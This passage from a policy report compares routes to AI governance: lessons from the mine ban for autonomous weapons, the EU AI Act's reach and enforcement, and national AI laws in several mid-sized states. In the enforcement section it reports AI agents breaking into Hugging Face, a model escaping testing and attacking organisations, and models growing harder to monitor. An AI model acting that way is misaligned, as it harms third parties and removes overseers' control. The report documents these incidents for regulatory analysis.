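Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty's effect on states outside it is harder to judge. By campaigners' counts, the number of countries producing mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen, and open trade in them nearly ended. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, so some of its restraint must have other causes, including the campaign that led to the ban. Demand may also have fallen because many armies had found better weapons.

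American restraint also proved reversible. President Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 and then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine since its invasion in 2022. The stigma against mines seems to have affected states that had little need for them at the time, but it had much less effect on a state fighting a major war.

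Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and argued that they couldn't give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, though the treaty doesn't provide for suspension. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay.

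Despite these departures, the mine ban treaty still binds its other members, and most of the destroyed mines won't be replaced. But the departures show that a ban without the great powers is weakest among the members with the most to fear from a great power. Poland would also be a doubtful member of an autonomous weapons treaty. It abstained on the 2025 resolution while preparing to leave the mine ban.

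The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. Mid-sized and small states negotiated it through the General Assembly without the nuclear powers, and by October 2025 it had 74 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons. The treaty may add to the stigma against these weapons, but it has not led any state to give up nuclear warheads.

### How far autonomous weapons resemble mines

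An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon because its victim sets it off, and no soldier decides at that moment whom to hurt. The objection that mines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers therefore applies quite well to a weapon that uses sensors to select people as targets.

But anyone who digs up a mine can see what it is, while a weapon's autonomy is mostly software. A drone that needed a pilot last week might choose its own targets after an update and look the same. Even the wreckage may not reveal whether a person approved the strike.

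Members of the Mine Ban Treaty declare how many mines they hold, and observers can watch the mines being destroyed. Inspectors could not verify the destruction of a targeting program this way, because a government could delete it in front of them and keep a copy. A limit on the number of drones would be easier to check, but it would also cover drones piloted by people.

The mine ban has very little verification, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would differ from it less in this respect than it may seem. Under the mine ban, governments report on themselves, and campaigners and journalists do much of the checking. That works tolerably well because new minefields injure people and experts can identify the mines. The equivalent evidence for an autonomous weapon is in design files, test results and the weapon's logs, which armies keep secret. A treaty could require members to keep such logs and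 hand them over after a disputed strike, but it would depend on the army under suspicion to supply the evidence.

The comparison holds up best on stigma. "Killer robots" is as effective a slogan as any disarmament campaign has had, and the weapons cause physical harm to people, the kind of harm that international norms have restrained most successfully. Egypt's delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that an algorithm must never have full control over decisions to kill, and few governments would publicly defend giving it that control.

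Armies might still want autonomous weapons, whereas most gave up little when they gave up mines. Deen reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calls drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and blames them for most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Many of those drones have human pilots, but an enemy can jam the radio link, which gives both sides a reason to let the drone finish an attack alone. A total ban like the one on mines would also cover some autonomous weapons that save lives, such as the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

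Supporters of a treaty have largely accepted this and favour a two-tier approach that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit systems that target people, which are the closest to mines and the easiest to stigmatise. The regulated tier would set rules on where a system may operate and how a commander supervises it. These rules have no real parallel in the mine ban, and compliance with them would be much harder to check.

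A treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover software that only recommends targets. If an officer approves each strike, however quickly, the weapon isn't autonomous by the UN definition. For now, REAIM's principles are the main international text that covers such software.

### Choosing between the routes

The usual argument for voluntary principles is that more states will accept them, including the powerful ones. That happened with REAIM in 2023, when both the United States and China signed. In 2026 only 35 states signed the voluntary text, while campaigners counted 98 that were willing to negotiate a binding one. Expressing support for negotiations commits a state to little, so the figure of 98 overstates support for a treaty. But REAIM has lost the broader acceptance that was supposed to make up for its not being binding.

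American behaviour in 2026 weakens the argument further. The United States declined to sign the voluntary norms proposed in A Coruña, then nine months later in Geneva defended voluntary norms as the alternative to a treaty. Mid-sized states had little to gain by softening their text for a government that would sign neither version.

This doesn't mean that these states should leave the CCW immediately. Løvold thinks that states serious about the problem must now go elsewhere. Rauf expects them to wait for the results of the 2027 and 2028 talks, and doubts that a process outside the CCW will start unless the majority finds the will for it. Waiting has a disadvantage that it didn't have with mines, a technology that had barely changed in decades. By 2028 more armies will have bought autonomous weapons, trained with them and found reasons to keep them.

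A sensible compromise would be to draft a narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people while the Geneva talks continue, and to open it for signature if Russia or the United States blocks a binding result in 2028. The mine ban took 19 months with a willing host and a ready draft, and the Dutch rolling text already supplies much of the draft for this one. Preparing openly might also help the Geneva talks, since a veto there would achieve less if the majority could adopt a treaty elsewhere.

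Such a treaty would bind its members' own forces and arms exporters, and might make the weapons embarrassing for other states to use. It would do little to restrain Russia in a war. It could also cause trouble between members and the United States, because allied armies share software and fight together. A Dutch or Canadian officer might have to refuse a system that the American unit beside them was using. Members of the mine ban have faced this problem for decades, but mines were never as central to how allied armies fight as AI is becoming.

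## Market size as leverage: the European Union

Unlike a majority vote at the UN, European Union rules can bind American companies without the US government's consent, because those companies want to sell in the EU market. This is an example of extraterritorial effect, the influence of one jurisdiction's rules on conduct outside it.

The best-known account of how this works is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect*. The EU writes strict rules for its own market, and foreign companies have to follow them to sell there. Many then apply the same standard everywhere, because running two production lines would cost more. The EU doesn't need a treaty or the consent of foreign governments for this. Maria Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU laws. Foreign governments can also adopt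 EU laws, which the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* distinguishes from companies choosing to apply EU standards.

Bradford sets five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to an inelastic target, meaning something that can't move away to avoid them. A company's conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning that following the strictest rule everywhere costs less than keeping a separate version for each market.

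### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The EU first planned to regulate only the uses of AI. Legislators added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

Every provider of a general-purpose model must now keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

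Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation among these risks. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, but the company can contest the label, and the Commission can also apply it to smaller models.

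The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 supplies the detail. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and send other companies more requests for information (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the code is soft law that makes a hard law more precise.

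The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents and evaluate a model, using independent experts and access to source code if necessary. It can order a company to reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also make a company's promises binding and close the case in return, as it does in competition law. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

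### Market, target and capacity

The EU has about 450 million people, many of them well off, and none of the leading American developers has left the market altogether. Bradford's first condition therefore holds, but the market gives the EU less leverage over AI than over cars or chemicals, because Europeans have few substitutes of their own for frontier models. Banning a frontier model would hurt both its developer and the European businesses that rely on it.

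The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model showed how Europe's inability to make such a product weakens the EU's position. Before the AI Office had its enforcement powers, European officials wanted access to Mythos to understand its cyber risks. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new model. The AI Act did give officials something to bargain with. A Commission spokesman said the EU would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

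Consumers are an inelastic target for regulation because hardly anyone emigrates to escape a product rule, whereas investors can move their money in a day. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell their models in the EU, so a company that sells there can't avoid it by moving its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco. But companies can train and test models anywhere, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The condition that targets be inelastic therefore holds for models on sale in the EU but mostly fails for those that stay inside an American laboratory.

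The EU has strong legal powers to regulate AI but is weakly staffed. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself, so enforcement does not depend on 27 national authorities, some of them slow or short of money, as it does under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A further regulation, in force since 10 August, governs how companies must provide access to a model and the proceedings that can lead to a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

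But the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office as a whole had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Christoph). A panel of 60 independent experts helps, but the AI Office still competes for staff with companies that pay far more. A team of 36 can send out questionnaires and read the answers, but it would probably struggle to test several developers' models at once.

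### Strict rules and the Digital Omnibus

The EU had the political will to pass strict rules in 2024, but keeping them has been harder. Schwab and colleagues summarise Leicht's argument that extraterritorial technology rules worked while they attracted little political attention, but that they now attract more. The US government objects when the EU fines American companies under its other digital laws, and European industry has lobbied to delay the 2024 rules.

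In September 2025 a Commission official told European legislators that the Commission would not generally pause application of the AI Act (Kroet 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*). Two months later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed a large part of the Act. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

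The main delay is for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps run a medical device.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems sold on their own | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
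| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market; otherwise unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply without technical standards, which were late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to let companies have standards and guidelines before the duties began. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, also wanted more time for companies to prepare. Governments were late too. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for enforcement, a step due the previous August.

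During the 2025 debate, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, said a delay would help companies that wanted less regulation altogether and could expose consumers to harmful products (IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament and another critic of delay, argued that enforcement would encourage businesses to adopt AI. She cited an estimate that only 13 percent of European companies were using it properly, and thought more would if they could trust the systems on sale, according to Dataconomy.

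The supporters' argument for delay is reasonable for high-risk systems, since a hospital supplier can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard. It would have been much weaker for frontier models, whose developers had had a code of practice since 2025. The Omnibus left the rules for those models unchanged, so the criticism that the EU keeps delaying its AI law applies mainly to the rules on how AI is used.

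The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. This strengthens the Office's authority but leaves its small staff with less time for each task.

### Whether developers can keep two standards

Scholars disagree about whether AI meets the condition of non-divisibility. Schwab and colleagues summarise one argument that it does not. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, and then had no financial reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers whatever their own laws require. Keeping two tiers costs little because the expensive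 part, training the model, is already done. Even on this view, frontier models may be an exception, because safety rules could eventually require changes to the model itself.

Schwab and colleagues cite Iradukunda (2025) for the opposite view, that companies that sign the code of practice will follow it everywhere. Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures all apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and that customising the model for each market would be expensive.

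Each argument holds for some of the duties. A developer can easily send incident reports only to Brussels. It can't protect a model's weights for Europe alone, because a thief who copies them in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, changes the weights, so a developer that wanted to limit it to Europe would need two versions of the model. But many safeguards are separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. A company could use these only in some countries, since a user's location is much easier to check than their nationality, which Anthropic could not verify in June.

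Testing is harder to classify. If a developer finds that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, that finding applies everywhere the model is sold. But the developer may start selling the model outside the EU before it finishes testing. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to launch in the EU a few weeks later than in other markets while companies complete their compliance work. During those weeks, American or Indian users would have the model without whatever protection the European assessment adds.

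A company can also divide its market by leaving Europe out. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. The AI Act's duties for models did not yet apply, but the decision shows that a developer can sometimes give up European users without changing what it offers elsewhere.

The effect outside Europe is therefore likely to be strongest for security and safety training and weakest for disclosure. A rule on how to train a model has little influence if developers learn the details after training has finished. Even a rule that applies worldwide adds nothing if developers would have done what it requires anyway.

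### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the requests as less simple than their title suggests. The Office expected companies to have their documents ready, to have appointed a representative, and to have signed the code or complied in another way. Companies whose models carry systemic risk got additional questions.

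The EU's leverage faced a harder test in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

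Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

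The Commission may lack authority over these incidents because they happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had never imagined agents escaping from a test. A Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Scannell and the official both spoke to Euronews, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises its report.

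Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording of the exemption, but it would leave the EU unable to act on some of the most serious incidents so far. The Commission might have a better case if it focused on duties that apply to models already on sale. A company that sells a frontier model in Europe must assess the model's risks properly, and an escape during testing may be evidence that the company's methods are poor.

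By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, so no developer yet faced a fine or a recall.

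Four months without a formal case isn't slow by the Commission's standards. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened its first proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups asked EU leaders to be ready to use every power in the AI Act, including fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

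### Changes outside Europe

Changes in a developer's worldwide conduct are difficult to attribute to the AI Act alone. The strongest candidates are the fuller safety frameworks that leading developers published as legal deadlines approached. A framework describes how a company treats its models everywhere, so the European deadline may well have influenced safety work done in California. But California's own law, which requires much the same document, came into force in the same period.

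Marking AI-generated content may be another example of the Brussels effect. OpenAI was among more than 180 organisations on the Commission's first list of signatories to a separate code on labelling such content. It has extended its invisible marks and records of a file's origin to audio, as 高 reported. If OpenAI marks audio for users everywhere, that would look like the Brussels effect, but the company may have planned the change for other reasons.

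Any safety changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after the summer's incidents will be just as hard to attribute to the European code. The US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies formal demands for documents on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI also faces lawsuits in California over the break-in at Hugging Face. The evidence would be clearer if a developer adopted a costly safeguard worldwide that the European code required but no American law did.

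### Why one mid-sized state can't copy the method

A developer will stay in a market if it earns more there than the rules cost it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes €2 billion a year in the EU before compliance costs. It will comply with safety rules that cost it €200 million a year. In a country with a twentieth of the EU's market, it would make only €100 million, so it would leave if that country imposed equally expensive rules of its own.

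Five such countries with one shared rule would together be worth €500 million to the developer, enough to keep it in those markets. But if each country had a different rule, and each rule cost another €200 million to follow, the developer would lose money in every one of them. A group of countries gets leverage from a joint market only if a company can comply once for all of them.

A small country that copies the EU's rules adds very little to a developer's costs, because the developer has already paid for the testing and the documents. So the country can probably have strict rules without losing access to models, but the EU decides what those rules are. Unlike most mid-sized states, India may have leverage of its own because it has so many users, although developers probably earn much less from each of them than in Europe.

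A single state would also find it hard to match the EU's regulatory capacity. Even Britain, which has the expertise in its AI Security Institute, would need a law giving a regulator power over developers. Its threat to exclude developers would also be less convincing than the EU's, because its market has only about 70 million people.

A group of rich states could be large enough. Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea, four of the countries in Carney's proposed coalition, have about 285 million people between them, nearly two-thirds as many as the EU. But they have no common legislature, regulator or court. Four parliaments would have to pass the same rules and four authorities interpret them the same way, and the GDPR shows how hard consistent enforcement is even under a shared law. Developers could also offer one of the four better terms for staying out. Regional blocs such as ASEAN and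 Mercosur have trade agreements, but neither has an authority that could fine an AI company on behalf of all its members.

Such a group would do better to accept the EU's code as proof of compliance than to write another one. It could also offer to help test models, and ask in return for a say in revising the code. The EU has reason to want partners, because its market alone hasn't produced the global rules it seeks. It renewed its push for an international pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Britain's testers would be especially useful to the EU's AI Office, which has 36 people to evaluate models.

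## National AI laws in mid-sized states

Many mid-sized states have passed binding rules on AI, though none can on its own make American developers follow its rules the way the EU can. South Korea has a general AI law with extra duties for the largest models. Brazil has rules for AI in its courts and elections, and Britain has made it a crime to possess AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Most of these states lack binding laws for the companies that train general-purpose models.

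### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

The best evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry guidance across 20 jurisdictions. They found 101 documents published by 30 July 2026 that defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or dealt with risks specific to such models. The search covered the EU itself, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore in Asia; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Australia.

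They extracted every provision, usually one section of a document, from these in four areas: assessing large-scale risks; evaluating models; prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded who has to act, how firm the wording is and what legal force the document has. Most of the 94 provisions that use "must" are in documents that are not legally binding, because a ministry can write "must" in guidance that no court would enforce.

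When the researchers looked for a provision, such as a Canadian duty to report incidents, and found none, they recorded an absence. They counted a search as complete only after an outside expert had seen the results and identified nothing further. In total, they recorded 382 provisions and 205 absences.

According to the study's abstract, sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but the conclusion puts the number at fifteen. The difference is probably Germany, which covers three areas only if EU law is counted. Both figures include Chile, although its only relevant document is a bill that has been before the legislature since 2024. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect the bill to advance in its present form.

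Binding provisions are much rarer, with 85 in all (22 percent). The EU has 26, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8, which leaves 21 for everyone else. Ten of the twenty have no binding national provisions, including Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Kenya, as well as France and Germany, where EU law applies.

Article 30 of South Korea's AI law only asks companies to make an effort to get certain kinds of AI certified in advance. One study's results list it as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers, but according to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The abstract seems closer to the truth, since a company can satisfy Article 30 by trying to get certified.

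Non-binding evaluation rules are common and usually lenient. In 90 of the 136 evaluation provisions, companies or agencies may assess themselves, and most provisions don't specify what counts as passing. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 target uses and 24 target capabilities. A regulator can test for a dangerous capability before release, but it can usually act against a use only after it has happened. One prohibition concerns chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

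Incident reporting is the weakest area. Half the sample has no reporting duty of its own, and outside the EU no model provider has a binding duty to report a serious incident. Only three provisions in the dataset include both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are European, and the third covers AI in Brazilian courts.

These gaps exist because governments have mostly assigned AI to existing regulators. Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies in the dataset existed before they took on AI. A bank regulator can tell banks how to use AI without waiting for parliament, but it has no authority over a laboratory in California. Its reporting rules also predate general-purpose AI, so if a model fails without leaking personal data, interrupting a service or making a suspicious payment, there may be no duty to report it.

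Because of this arrangement, the 22 percent figure understates how much these rules matter to the businesses they cover. For example, the UAE central bank's 2026 guidance on AI isn't legally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Australia has 45 provisions in all, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but its binding ones likewise apply only to particular sectors.

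The study is a working paper. The team extracted 116 records by hand and used Claude Opus to extract the other 471, including 98 from translated texts. Researchers checked each record against the original, but none of them read Korean, German, Hebrew or Arabic well, so some errors may remain. The dispute over Article 30 shows how much can depend on one Korean verb. The data leave out defence and national security. The four areas come partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. The researchers recorded what the documents require but did not check whether anyone complies.

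### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It made South Korea the first country to set safety requirements for high-performance AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), though the EU had already done so as a bloc. The act covers generative AI, "high-impact" AI in areas such as lending and hiring, and the largest models. Providers of generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI and label realistic images, video and sound. Operators of high-impact AI must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. If a system is both large and high-impact, both sets of duties apply, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains.

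A model counts as one of the largest only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it is capable of broadly affecting fundamental rights. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. A draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* adds incident management and requires companies to submit their results.

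The first condition alone excludes many frontier models. EU law would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, but the same model falls outside the Korean category. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below the Korean threshold, so the company could sell some of the world's most capable models in South Korea without having to meet any of the duties for large models.

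The act does more to give the government someone to deal with. It applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the thresholds above which a company without a Korean office may have to appoint a representative there:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
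- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year; or
- an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

The representative is legally responsible for answering the government's questions and for safety reports. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named those two companies as examples.

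The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), roughly a fiftieth of California's. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying an order to correct a violation. A developer that neglects its risk assessment is therefore fined only if it also disobeys an order to do one. The ministry's strongest power is to suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

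Companies face little risk of fines for now. South Korea's science ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The ministry then granted a grace period of at least a year, ending in January 2027, with exceptions for serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. ETNews (2026) reported in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for an extension in December 2026 because the detailed criteria were still not final, and that the government had not yet decided.

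South Korea chose a broad law with light penalties mainly because the government wanted to help its AI industry grow. Officials presented the act as a starting point. CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* quotes one telling journalists that it "passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". South Korea also has its own model developers, so a general law applies to more companies there than it would in a country that imports nearly all its AI.

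In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend South Korea's AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety, and another would drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the national AI strategy committee decided in November to revise existing laws before writing new ones. A draft from the ministry's study group, which ETNews (2026) described in *AI기본법 '용어 정비·최소규제 유지' 가닥*, would keep regulation of general-purpose AI to a minimum.

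Some of the act's basic terms are still unclear. At a seminar covered by 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duty to tell applicants about the AI. Kang pointed out that applicants who don't know AI was involved can hardly challenge the decision.

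### Japan's promotion law

Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion act in May 2025. The act created an AI policy headquarters under the prime minister and assigned it to prepare a national plan. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and give advice, but the act includes no fines. Schwab and colleagues record no binding law on general-purpose AI for Japan, presumably because the act sets no specific duties in the four areas they examine.

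Japan's government worried that the country had fallen behind in AI investment and use, and it didn't want to discourage companies further. It also argued that existing laws on crime, privacy and copyright already dealt with many of the harms.

Japanese guidance may be stricter in practice than it looks. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Public purchasing adds commercial pressure, including on American developers that want Japanese government contracts. Under a guideline from June 2026, suppliers of generative AI to the government must complete check sheets, with checks before a system's release and after any major update to the model.

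But the claim about obedience comes from one anonymous expert, and it describes a relationship that Japanese ministries have built with companies over decades. OpenAI may not feel bound in the same way, particularly for products it sells only to consumers.

### Britain's postponed frontier bill

Britain is the clearest case of a government that planned to bind frontier developers and then held back. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out planned legislation, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. Ministers intended to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and to establish the testing institute in law.

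The UK government delayed its AI bill in early 2025, reportedly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. That summer it delayed the bill again in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright, which AI companies and the creative industries were openly fighting over. Two years after the King's Speech there was still no bill. As of the end of July 2026, Schwab and colleagues found AI bills in committee only in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

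Relations with Washington and the hope of American investment probably explain most of the delay. The government also had less to gain from a law than it first appeared, because developers already let the AI Security Institute test their models. A legal duty might have made them cooperate less willingly. It would have protected the institute's access to models if a company changed its mind, but not against an American order like the one in June 2026.

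In the meantime Britain has relied on sectoral law. All twelve of its binding AI provisions are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. Banks are unlikely to ignore the statement, even though it isn't a statute, because two of the three bodies regulate them.

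### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada got further than Britain. In June 2022 its government introduced Bill C-27, which included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act for high-impact systems, and it later proposed amendments to cover general-purpose systems. The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended parliament before resigning. Mark Carney's government has chosen not to bring the AI part back, which is more telling than the bill's death because parliament never voted it down.

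The bill had little support by then. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, blames a consultation that industry dominated and that left out workers and civil society. It also cites 260 complaints by ten American technology lobby groups to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries, with Canada among the main targets. Most of the complaints it describes concern data flows, digital taxes and cloud services, so they are only indirect evidence about AI law. In a poll the centre cites, 85 percent of Canadians wanted regulation, so voters don't seem to have been the obstacle.

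In place of the bill, Canada has a voluntary code for generative AI, a testing institute and a 2026 strategy called "AI for All". The strategy includes a promise to expand the institute but no new duties for companies. A Canadian expert who spoke to Schwab and colleagues did not expect a general AI law and said the government's priority was commercialisation. The expert also thought the code carried little weight because the major frontier developers had not signed it.

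### Singapore and Brazil

Singapore publishes voluntary guidance on safety testing, attempts to break a model's safeguards and the protection of training data, in more technical detail than most governments provide. The firmest promise in the testing guidance is that the government itself will test frontier models. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting serious incidents but doesn't define how serious they must be. This approach suits a small, open economy that wants American and Chinese companies to do business there and trust its tests. A strict law could drive developers away, and Singapore's market is too small to draw them back.

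Brazil has taken the opposite course, with mixed success. A general AI bill, before Congress since May 2023, would require providers to assess risks, test their systems and report incidents. It reflects a Brazilian preference for giving people enforceable rights over technology. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but it was still in committee at the end of July 2026. Meanwhile, Brazil's judicial council and electoral court used their own rule-making powers to regulate AI in the courts and synthetic material in election campaigns. As a result, Brazil has more binding provisions than any jurisdiction except the EU.

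Schwab and colleagues find that the most demanding draft laws in their sample come from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, while countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary rules. Governments with fewer AI companies at home may well face less lobbying. But a strict draft is easy to write, and none of the four had become law, so it is too early to conclude that these countries regulate AI more strictly.

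### The approaches compared

In the table, the columns on who tests and on penalties refer to general-purpose models unless they mention something else.

| Jurisdiction | Legal form | Who is bound | Who tests models | Penalties | Main international activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
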